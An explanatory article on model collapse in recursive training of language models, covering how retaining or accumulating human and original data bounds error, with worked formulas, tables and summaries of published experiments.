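# Keeping human data in recursive training: how much is needed, and of what kind

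## Recursive training and where human data enters it

Recursive training is the training of machine-learning models on data that earlier models produced. It is now an ordinary part of building large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which learn from very large collections of text. Developers use it partly because human text is limited. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) predicts that fresh, high-quality human text will run out soon, whereas a model can write synthetic text in any quantity. Recursive training is also hard to avoid, because anyone who collects web pages also collects model output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet increasingly full of synthetic content that looks just like real content.

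Each model reproduces its training data imperfectly, and the next model learns from its output. Depending on the set-up, the errors can accumulate until the models are useless, which researchers call model collapse, or they can level off. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data stays in the training set, and how the size of that set changes over time.

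### The loop

A developer collects documents, trains a model on them, samples new documents from the model, and puts some of those into the training set for the next model. One pass through these steps is a generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the source of the next training set as a mixture:

p_next = α · p_model + β · p_previous + γ · p_original

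A proportion α of the next model's training data comes from the newest model, β from the previous generation's data, and γ from the original distribution, with α + β + γ = 1. When α = 1, the next model is trained only on its predecessor's output.

People can enter this loop by writing text, by labelling or ranking it, or by selecting which outputs to keep. Writing mattered most in the early recipes. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, began with about 10,000 instruction examples, mainly written by humans. The later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic. Labelling and selecting can look alike. When a user of the image generator Midjourney picks one of several pictures, the choice is a label if the company uses it to teach a model what people like, and a selection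 if the picture itself goes into the next training set.

Models can take over much of this work. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) starts from a verified dataset, such as human data. In each round, the pipeline generates a large bank of candidate prompts, keeps a much smaller batch that targets the current model's weaknesses, gets answers from a strong labeller, and fine-tunes the same base model from its original weights on all the data verified so far. In such a loop, human data may enter only at the start.

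### Replacing, accumulating and adding fresh data

Suppose the first model is trained on 1,000 human-written documents, and in every later round the newest model writes 1,000 synthetic ones. Which old documents the developer keeps then determines the human share, the fraction of training documents that people wrote.

| Scheme | Training set after round t | Human share, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
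|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original data plus newest batch only | 1,000 human, 1,000 synthetic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accumulate | 1,000 human, 1,000 × t synthetic | 50% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Accumulate, with 1,000 fresh human documents a round | 1,000 × (t + 1) human, 1,000 × t synthetic | 66.7% | 54.5% | 52.4% |

Under the replace scheme, each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Under the accumulate scheme, it trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data made so far. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, consider accumulation more realistic because developers have been adding to their training sets rather than replacing them. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. The scheme in the second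 row keeps the original data but discards old synthetic batches. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) treats it as a third framework.

The 1,000 original documents that stay in the set are retained human data. Documents that people write later, and that the developer adds in a later round, are fresh human data. Fresh documents might contain something the original 1,000 lacked, whereas reusing a retained document adds no new information about what people write. A claim about the human share can refer to each newly added batch or to the whole training set, and the two can differ. In the bottom row of the table, the human share of each new batch stays at 50 percent, but the human share of the whole training set starts at two thirds and falls towards a half.

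When data accumulate, the number of human documents stays constant while their share falls. After 99 rounds, all thousand originals remain, but they make up only 1 percent of the set. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found that test loss on real data did not diverge even as the real share went to zero in this way. They also tested a variant for developers with a fixed computing budget, in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. If that subset were 1,000 documents from the pool in the example, the round 10 model would train on about 91 of the 1,000 human documents.

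### Preference pairs, reward models and policies

Human data can be people's judgments of text as well as text they wrote. To make a chat assistant helpful, developers show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The two responses and the annotator's choice form a preference pair. Lambert explains that this method is appealing because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect. Some annotation schemes use an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the rating to a choice between the two before training.

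Most developers collect these preference judgements on responses from their current family of models, because pairs built from other models' output help less. A human preference pair is therefore typically synthetic text with a human label, and the human may contribute only a single bit.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

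P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a probability of one half, a 1-point lead gives it 73 percent, and a 3-point lead gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. With A ahead by 1 point, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

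The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. It also assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some random error, which is not always true. If half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they would be if everyone were indifferent. Lambert warns that, in practice, disagreement that looks like noise may reflect real differences between users, which the reward model then averages away.

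Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to train the policy, the language model that will serve users. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, the algorithm seeks the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the model it started as. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point; a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. No person looks at the responses during this stage. Whatever the reward model failed to learn about human judgement is missing from the signal, and the policy's new responses may then supply the pairs for the next generation.

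Developers can also have a language model, instead of a human annotator, choose between the two responses in a preference pair. They give the model the prompt and both responses, often with a written principle to apply, and record its choice as an AI label. Developers use AI labels mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Labeling 100,000 pairs would therefore cost at least $100,000 with people and less than $1,000 with a model. AI labels also arrive quickly, so a small team can repeat an experiment it could otherwise run only once.

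Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Random mistakes by annotators tend to cancel out over many pairs, but adding pairs does not remove a consistent bias, such as the preference for their own style of answer that several studies have found in language models used as judges. Lambert reports that academic work often finds the two kinds of label about equally good for training, but that companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Because the companies publish little about this data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are right.

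### What counts as collapse

Researchers agree that recursive training can go wrong, but they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Four ideas are the most important.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, collapse means that error on real test data grows without limit over the generations. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse" as the model putting all its probability on a single token. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses the tails of the distribution (the rare cases), from a late one, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has much less variety. Other researchers define collapse as a change in the scaling curve, which relates a model's error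 to the amount of data it trained on. In their definition, synthetic data has changed the curve so that adding data reduces error less than it used to.

A model can lose the tails of its training distribution with little change in its average loss. Suppose 1 percent of the documents are in a rare dialect, and the model's loss on them doubles from 2 to 4 while its loss on everything else stays at 2. The average loss rises only from 2.00 to 2.02, so anyone watching it for runaway error would miss the problem, even though the model would be much worse for speakers of the dialect.

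Two groups have disagreed about whether the same published experiment showed collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on pictures of faces that included its own output. They measured error as the distance between generated and real images, using a standard metric. The error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because their definition covered any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the two groups defined collapse differently. Results from the small language model trained by Shumailov and colleagues could be disputed in the same way, because its error also levelled off even as it began to produce text that the original model would never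 have written.

Both readings of the StyleGAN2 run are defensible, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to ship the fifth model cares that its images have become twice as bad, while someone asking whether the fiftieth model will be worthless cares about the plateau. A few generations of results cannot prove that the error stays bounded forever, though; that requires a theorem, which depends on assumptions. And if "no collapse" means only that the error is bounded, the error may still be well above that of a model trained on real data alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* therefore uses a stricter test, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

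### Real data and human data

Theory papers call their uncontaminated data "real", meaning samples from the target distribution, the one that the model is meant to match. Such data need not come from humans. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their result for a linear model in which each real data point is a random input with a label computed from a fixed rule plus random noise, so a random number generator could supply unlimited real data. In their experiments, the real data include molecular structures and photographs of faces. For the language models, the real data are TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so the "real" text is itself synthetic. The experiment is still sound because the target was the distribution of TinyStories, and the original stories were true samples from it.

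The human origin of data matters when a model is meant to reproduce what people write or predict what they prefer. If a model should write as people do, including things that few people write, then human text is a sample from the target, while model output is an approximation that may be missing some of the tail. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that human data matters for any task that depends on the tails. If a reward model should predict people's preferences, a person's choice is a sample from the target and an AI label is a guess about it. In mathematics, the target may instead be the correct answer, which a program can often check, so developers can build preference pairs from right and wrong solutions without human annotators.

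Data written by humans may not come from the right target either. Lambert leaves open whether paid annotators, following a company's written instructions, express the preferences of the people who will use the product, or even their own. Web text that appears to be human-written may also be model output. If a fifth of the "fresh human documents" in the bottom row of the table were model output, the human share of each new batch would be 40 percent, but the developer would still record it as 50 percent.

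## What happens when synthetic data replaces human data

Shumailov and colleagues analysed the replace scheme in the theoretical part of their 2024 *Nature* article. The first published version set the wrong pair of mixture weights to zero. Their 2025 *Author Correction* gives the intended condition as β = γ = 0, which leaves the newest model as the only source of data.

### Where the errors come from

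Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. One is sampling error, which arises because a training set is finite. A thousand draws rarely match the true proportions exactly, and they may miss rare items. This error disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the distribution, however much data it gets. For example, a single bell curve cannot match data with two peaks. If the peaks lie at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best single curve peaks at 0, where its density is nearly thirty times that of the original distribution.

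The remaining source of error, called functional approximation error, is imperfect training. The optimiser may favour some solutions over others, or the training objective may reward the wrong thing. This error would persist even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything.

The two-peak example also shows why the damage persists in later generations. The second model trains on samples from the single bell curve and can fit them almost perfectly. Its training loss looks fine, but its data contain no sign of the original two peaks. Expressivity error on its own therefore does permanent harm in the first generation and adds none later.

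Sampling error, by contrast, is added in every round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe the result as a random walk. Suppose each model estimates the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation is known to be 1, using n samples from the previous model. The mean squared error after t rounds is then t/n. With n = 100, the estimate from real data is typically off by about 0.1, and the estimate after 100 rounds by about 1, a full standard deviation. Each estimate is unbiased for the previous model's mean, so nothing pulls later estimates back towards the true mean. Test error in linear regression also grows steadily.

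Larger synthetic datasets make the steps of the walk smaller. Xu and colleagues show that, for unbiased estimators, the dataset must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded. Doubling it every round is enough to keep the total squared error in the example from exceeding 2/n, twice the error from real data alone. But by round 10 the developer would need to generate 1,024 times as many samples as there were at the start. If the estimation method is substantially biased, the dataset must grow even faster.

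### How a rare token disappears

A token with a true probability of 0.001 will appear once, on average, in a training set of 1,000 independent samples, but the probability that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the token is absent, a model that sets each probability to the observed frequency will give it a probability of zero. The model will never generate the token, so the next training set won't contain it either, and no later model in the loop can recover it.

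The loss of a token is strictly permanent only for models that copy the token frequencies in their training data. A neural language model gives every token at least a little probability, so it can produce one that its training data lacked. How often it does so depends on how the network generalises, because the data no longer contain any evidence about the token.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word survives when every model copies frequencies. The answer depends mainly on how often the word occurred in the original corpus. For a corpus of a million words, with every synthetic corpus the same size, their formula gives these chances of survival:

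| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues tested their predictions on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, by repeatedly generating a million tokens from simple models that count short word sequences. The share of distinct items surviving stayed within the theoretical bounds, even for longer sequences that the theory did not strictly cover.

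### How a bell curve narrows

Continuous data lose variety in a similar way. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to n samples from the last one by maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For the variance, this means averaging the squared distances from the sample mean. The sample mean lies in the middle of the sample, closer to the points than the true mean usually does, so the estimate comes out too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After t rounds,

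expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100 and t = 100, about 37 percent of the original variance is left.

Statisticians normally correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at its original value in every round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any particular run still goes to zero with probability one. Both results hold because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. A rise of 50 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the original, although the average change is zero. For n = 100, a typical run with the corrected estimator loses about 1 percent of its variance per round and has roughly 0.004 percent left after 1,000 rounds, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up.

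Xu and colleagues analyze a simple version in which the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. As the loop continues, the mean squared error of the variance estimate grows without limit, yet the probability that the estimate lies below any given positive threshold approaches one. Researchers could therefore report exploding error or vanishing diversity from the same loop, depending on which they track.

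Suresh and colleagues show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. With a million samples per round, even the biased estimator needs about 10,000 rounds to lose 1 percent of its expected variance, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation for serious damage to common content within ten rounds. It does explain the loss of the rarest content, because a word that occurs once has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the corpus is.

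### Total collapse to one token

Total collapse onto a single token is certain in the fully synthetic loop that *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* analyses. The analysis fixes one context, meaning the words so far, and follows the probabilities of the next token. Each model sets them to the frequencies among n samples from the previous model. Let S be the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token, so that S = 1 means no variety at all. After t rounds its expected value is

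S_t = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t × (1 − S_0)

Two draws from the new model come from the same training example with probability 1/n, and are then identical. Otherwise they come from different examples and match as often as two draws from the previous model. The chance that two draws differ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n, the same as the Gaussian's expected variance.

Eventually only one token remains, and the probability that it is a given token equals that token's original probability. Our token with probability 0.001 will usually vanish, but in one run out of a thousand it will be the only token left. The expected time to total collapse is between order n and order n² rounds, and simulations suggest that it is close to proportional to n. Because n is the number of examples of a single context, a rare context can collapse quickly even in a huge corpus.

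The theorem covers only sampling error and treats every context as a separate symbol, whereas real networks share what they learn between similar contexts. As a more realistic check, researchers in the same study trained a small GPT-2-style model on Shakespeare to predict one character at a time. They treated this model as the truth and trained successors with the same architecture. Under full replacement, the successors' predictions drifted further from the original model's with each generation, but mixing in original data kept the drift stable.

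In simulations with 10 samples per generation, taking the samples from the last few models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When the samples came at random from the original data and all earlier models, only one of 100 runs collapsed completely within 500 generations.

The study also analyses a partly synthetic loop, in which each model trains on the N original samples plus n new ones from the latest model. The expected drift from the first model then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. However, the theorem guarantees small drift only if n grows no faster than the logarithm of N, so the synthetic data would have to be exponentially scarcer than the real data. With 65 possible tokens and a million real samples, keeping the guaranteed drift within 0.1, on a scale where 2 means no overlap, limits n to at most 8 synthetic samples.

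That condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In each round, the original data multiply both the inherited drift and the new sampling error by n/(N + n). With s possible tokens, the new sampling error is at most √(s/n) on average, and summing over all rounds gives a total expected drift of at most √(sn)/N. In the example, 1,000 synthetic samples would cause an expected drift of at most 0.0003. The theorem is good evidence that retaining real data stops the drift from growing, but its exponential limit should not guide how much synthetic data a developer uses.

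### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. They fine-tuned it on Wikitext-2, then cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on the continuations and repeated the process up to generation 9. They ran the whole experiment with five random seeds.

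The article reports performance on the original test text as perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real data and 34 afterward. In the arm that kept no original data, the article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but doesn't explain how a start at 20 fits with the earlier figure of 34. In the other arm, each new generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and the article reports only minor degradation.

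The outputs also got visibly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 still wrote about architecture, but generation 5 listed languages and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Because much of the text was repetitive, the researchers tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity and did not prevent collapse.

The comparison between the arms suggests that retaining a modest amount of human data helps a lot, but the arms also differed in training length. The arm with no original data trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and the arm with 10 percent trained for ten. The loop also differed from the one in the theorems. Real text still served as prompts, which probably kept the models closer to the original subject matter. But the models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial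 continuations at each step and so favours likely text. This makes the synthetic data narrower than the model's own distribution, even before any sampling error. The experiment shows that a small model can deteriorate within ten generations under this recipe, but the rate may not carry over to larger models or to ordinary random sampling.

### What disappears first, and how early it shows

*SynthSentry* (2026), summarising earlier research on scaling laws, describes the tail of the distribution as cut off rather than evenly thinned. Similarly, in the survival table above, most words that occurred once are gone after ten rounds, while nearly all those that occurred a hundred times remain. *SynthSentry* also refers to a "fluency-versus-facts divergence", in which a language model's text can remain fluent while its facts go wrong. Even at generation 0, the OPT-125m run produced a passage in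 good English that dated the same church to both the 18th century and the late 19th.

A rare group can also lose its most typical members while a count of the whole group looks normal. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found this with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their proper share. The experiment added random noise to the synthetic data between rounds, which pushed other items across the classifier's boundary into the "bag" category and moved typical bags away from its centre. Each round also included fresh real images, so these conditions were milder than pure replacement.

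Several groups have looked for warning signs that appear before performance drops. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracked the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 through ten generations on Wikitext-2. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell before its perplexity on validation text began to rise. Entropy also fell first in 25 generations of image classification. But that experiment deliberately sharpened the labels each model passed on, making them more confident, so some of the early fall in entropy came from the experiment's design.

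*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only a model's outputs. Another model turns each output into a vector, and the measure is the logarithm of a determinant that reflects how much of the vector space the outputs fill, which is very little when they are nearly identical. Halving the spread in a direction few outputs use lowers the score as much as halving it in a common one, so the measure can detect losses that an average would hide. A developer can estimate the score from a subset of the outputs, with an error that depends mainly on the subset's size.

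*Entropy Collapse* (2025) disputes that such signals can work in general. It proves that, within a certain class of mathematical models, collapse happens abruptly, with no build-up, so entropy gives no warning. The GPT-2 result shows that at least one real training loop behaves differently, though one small model is weak evidence about others.

Collapse is easier to recognise as it begins than to predict. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) calculated several indicators from perplexity values read off the published OPT-125m graphs. One compares the current rise in perplexity with the largest rise so far in the same run. It jumped at the onset of collapse and stayed high, which confirms that the damage lasted but gives no advance warning. The paper had to define another indicator differently here than for financial markets and recommender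 systems, which weakens the case for a universal warning sign.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the loss of rare groups can be predicted, because they fixed their forecasts before running the loops. They trained many models for a single generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and measured how much of the rare group's core each model reproduced. They then used these results to calculate the probability that the core would fall below half its proper share after six rounds. In one test on two-dimensional data, the rare group made up 5 percent of the target distribution, and 40 of the 128 training examples in each round were fresh real data. They forecast a 25.6 percent risk and observed a rate of 26.4 percent. The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of generator. It was 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard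 version of the diffusion method DDIM, because its outliers kept drifting from round to round, so results from a single generation did not predict the sixth.

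## Why keeping the original data bounds the error

If the developer keeps the original data and every synthetic batch instead of replacing them, each round still adds error, but less than the round before, and the total error stays below a fixed limit. The simplest proof is for linear regression and is only a few lines long.

### A loop of linear regressions

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analysed the loop under replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted their analysis to accumulating data. Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve. Its label is

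y = w* · x + noise

where w* is the list of d true weights and the noise has variance s². The original dataset has T examples, and least squares picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. To make synthetic data, the loop reuses the same T inputs and labels them with the latest model's predictions plus new noise of the same variance. The test error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free label of a new input.

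Because the labels are noisy, the first model misses the true weights by a random error, e₁. This error is zero on average, and its expected squared size is

s²d / (T − d − 1)

The bound on the error grows with the noise and the number of weights, d, and shrinks as the number of examples, T, rises. The formula requires T to be at least d + 2.

Under replacement, the second model learns from the first model's labels. It misses the first model's weights by a new error, e₂, and therefore misses the true weights by e₁ + e₂. After n rounds the total is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Each new error is zero on average whatever the earlier ones were, so the expected squares simply add up:

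test error under replacement = s²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Round 1 here is the fit to the original data. Dohmatob and colleagues count only the synthetic rounds and add the error from clean data as a separate term.

Under accumulation, the training set in round n consists of n equally large batches with the same inputs, so the fit to the whole set is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n − 1 batches average out to the previous model, wₙ₋₁. The newest batch on its own would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Averaging all n batches gives

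wₙ = (n − 1)/n × wₙ₋₁ + 1/n × (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its error moves the model by only eₙ/n. In the squared error this becomes 1/n², and the total is

test error under accumulation = s²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many terms it has, the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The first error, e₁, keeps its full weight in this formula even though the original data shrink to 1/n of the set. Every later batch gets its labels from a model that already contains e₁, so the synthetic data repeat that error without making it larger or smaller.

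### Retention or volume?

With s² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the error of the first model is 10/100, or 0.1. The test error then develops as follows:

| Round | Replace | Purely synthetic set, as large as the accumulated one | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100.000 | 0.749 | 0.164 |

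If the squares of the true weights add up to 1, a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1.0. Ten rounds of replacement would leave the trained model no better than that, while ten rounds of accumulation would raise its error by about half.

Volume alone does not explain the advantage of accumulating data. By round 10 the accumulating developer trains on 1,110 examples and the replacing developer on 111, but the middle column shows a scheme that trains on as many examples as accumulation without keeping the original data. In that scheme, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as a control, the model in round i trains on i × T examples, all from the latest model. The larger set cuts the squared error added in round i to 1/i of what replacement adds, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, like the logarithm of n. Over ten rounds this developer generates 5,994 synthetic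 examples, six times as many as under accumulation, and still ends up with nearly twice the error. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that synthetic datasets must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded.

The same algebra shows that in this loop, old data of either kind can stop the error from growing, but the original data do it best. If the developer deletes the 111 original examples after round 1 but keeps every synthetic batch, the error levels off at 0.264, because the early synthetic batches preserve most of what the first model learned from the originals. If the developer keeps only the originals and the newest synthetic batch, the error levels off at 0.133, which is lower than under full accumulation, because the originals are always half of the set and pull each model halfway back toward them.

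Whether accumulation counts as collapse also depends on the definition, because the error stays bounded but ends up 64 percent above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that replacement makes the error grow without bound but doesn't make the variance vanish, so a test that measures only lost variety would not detect the problem.

### Bell curves and other models

Kazdan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, worked out what accumulation does to the narrowing bell curve. Let n now be the number of samples per round. Where replacement multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n in every round, accumulation multiplies it by 1 − 1/(n·i²) in round i. The accumulation factors approach 1 so fast that their product stays above zero, and a formula of Euler's gives the limit:

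expected variance → original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

If the original data is kept, about 84 percent of the variance is never lost when n = 10, and about 98 percent when n = 100. If each round's data replaces the last, 0.003 percent remains after 100 rounds when n = 10, and 37 percent when n = 100.

The estimated mean also converges, and its expected squared error approaches the original variance times one minus the same fraction. If the original variance is 1, this limit is 0.157 for n = 10 and 0.0164 for n = 100, which are 1.57 and 1.64 times the first model's errors of 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio approaches π²/6 as n grows, as in the regression.

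Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same π²/6 factor applies to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Their result holds for a fixed number of rounds as the sample size goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish how much data a developer needs for many rounds of training.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, filled that gap. In their loop, the latest model generates n samples per round, and the next model is the maximum-likelihood fit to all data collected so far. They prove that, with high probability, the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones is at most a constant times √(log d / n), where d is the number of parameters. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. The number of rounds affects only how large n must be for the theorem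 to apply, and that minimum grows very slowly. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises it less than sixteenfold. The core of the proof is the same as in the regression argument. When the likelihood is smooth, the batch from round i moves the parameters by about 1/i of that batch's error.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the target distribution exactly, that different settings give different distributions, and that all settings allow the same set of possible outputs. Near the true setting, the log-probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, with limits on their second and third derivatives and very few large gradients. Every small change to the parameters must also have a detectable effect on the data, meaning that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite.

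Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every token some probability, so the set of possible outputs never changes. The exact match is probably the least realistic condition for human text, because no language model contains the precise distribution of human writing. By assuming an exact match, the theorem leaves out expressivity error. Large networks also have many parameters that can change while barely affecting the output, which could make the constant in the theorem enormous. The result explains why accumulation can work indefinitely, but nobody can use it to calculate the error of a real language model.

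In practice, a model may also train on the output of other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* extends the regression loop to several models that learn from one another. If all the models would do about equally well on natural data, whether a particular model collapses depends only on its place in the network that links each model to the models whose output it trains on. If one model is much worse than the rest, perhaps because it had far fewer examples, then according to the paper any model that trains on the weaker model's output should collapse, whatever the network looks like.

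### When accumulation is not enough

Barzilai and Shamir also built cases in which a model collapses even though the developer never discards any data. In each case, maximum likelihood works well on real data, and more real data always bring the model closer to the truth.

In one example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can represent this distribution exactly, but if the data seem to end slightly below 1, it must also put a little probability between 2 and 3, where real data never occur. Part of that probability is in a narrow spike. The largest of n real samples always falls a little short of 1, so the first model puts a probability of roughly 1/(4n) between 2 and 3. It is still an excellent model, but when it generates n samples, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one lands in that region.

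The second model can increase its likelihood by placing its spike on that stray sample, and the family is built so that the spike becomes much narrower and taller as its share of the total probability increases. The best-fitting model therefore moves a substantial part of its probability into the wrong region. The original samples still make up half of the training set, but the gain in likelihood from that single point outweighs the loss on them.

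This family of distributions has to be chosen to suit the sample size, n. Barzilai and Shamir's other example works for every sample size, though the collapse takes more rounds. The number of rounds can grow as slowly as log log n, which is 2.6 for a million samples and 3.0 for a billion, so collecting more data hardly delays the collapse.

Both constructions are artificial, as their inventors acknowledge. They work only because tiny changes in the parameters produce huge changes in the distribution, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a counterexample could exist without such sensitivity. The examples still refute the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse.

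A more ordinary failure comes from errors that go in the same direction every round. Kazdan and colleagues found this failure in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. Sampling from the estimate means picking a data point and adding random noise as wide as the bump, so the synthetic data are always slightly more spread out than the data used to build the estimate. Under replacement, every round adds the full variance of the bump. Under accumulation, round i adds only 1/i of it, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the test loss eventually diverges if the bumps keep the same width.

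Under accumulation, the variance grows very slowly. If each bump has a variance of 0.01, 100 rounds add only about 0.05 to the variance of the data, compared with 1.0 under replacement. Narrowing the bumps as the pool of data grows, which is standard practice, keeps the total increase finite. In experiments on four toy datasets, accumulation kept the loss fairly stable for 100 rounds and sometimes lowered it.

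The regression avoids this problem because its errors are random. Random errors partly cancel, so only their squares add up, with weights of 1/i², whereas systematic errors add up directly, with weights of 1/i. Language models can also introduce systematic errors, as when beam search favoured likely text in every round of the OPT-125m experiment. The theory suggests that accumulating data would greatly slow the resulting drift but might not stop it.

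### Experiments with neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, using the GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs. They trained them from scratch on TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories that, as noted earlier, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. After each round, the latest model generated a synthetic dataset of the same size. A newly initialised model then made a single pass through either the new dataset alone or everything accumulated so far. The table gives the loss on held-out stories from the original dataset, where lower is better:

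| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, purely synthetic set of the accumulated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
| GPT-2, 9M, one fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
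| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

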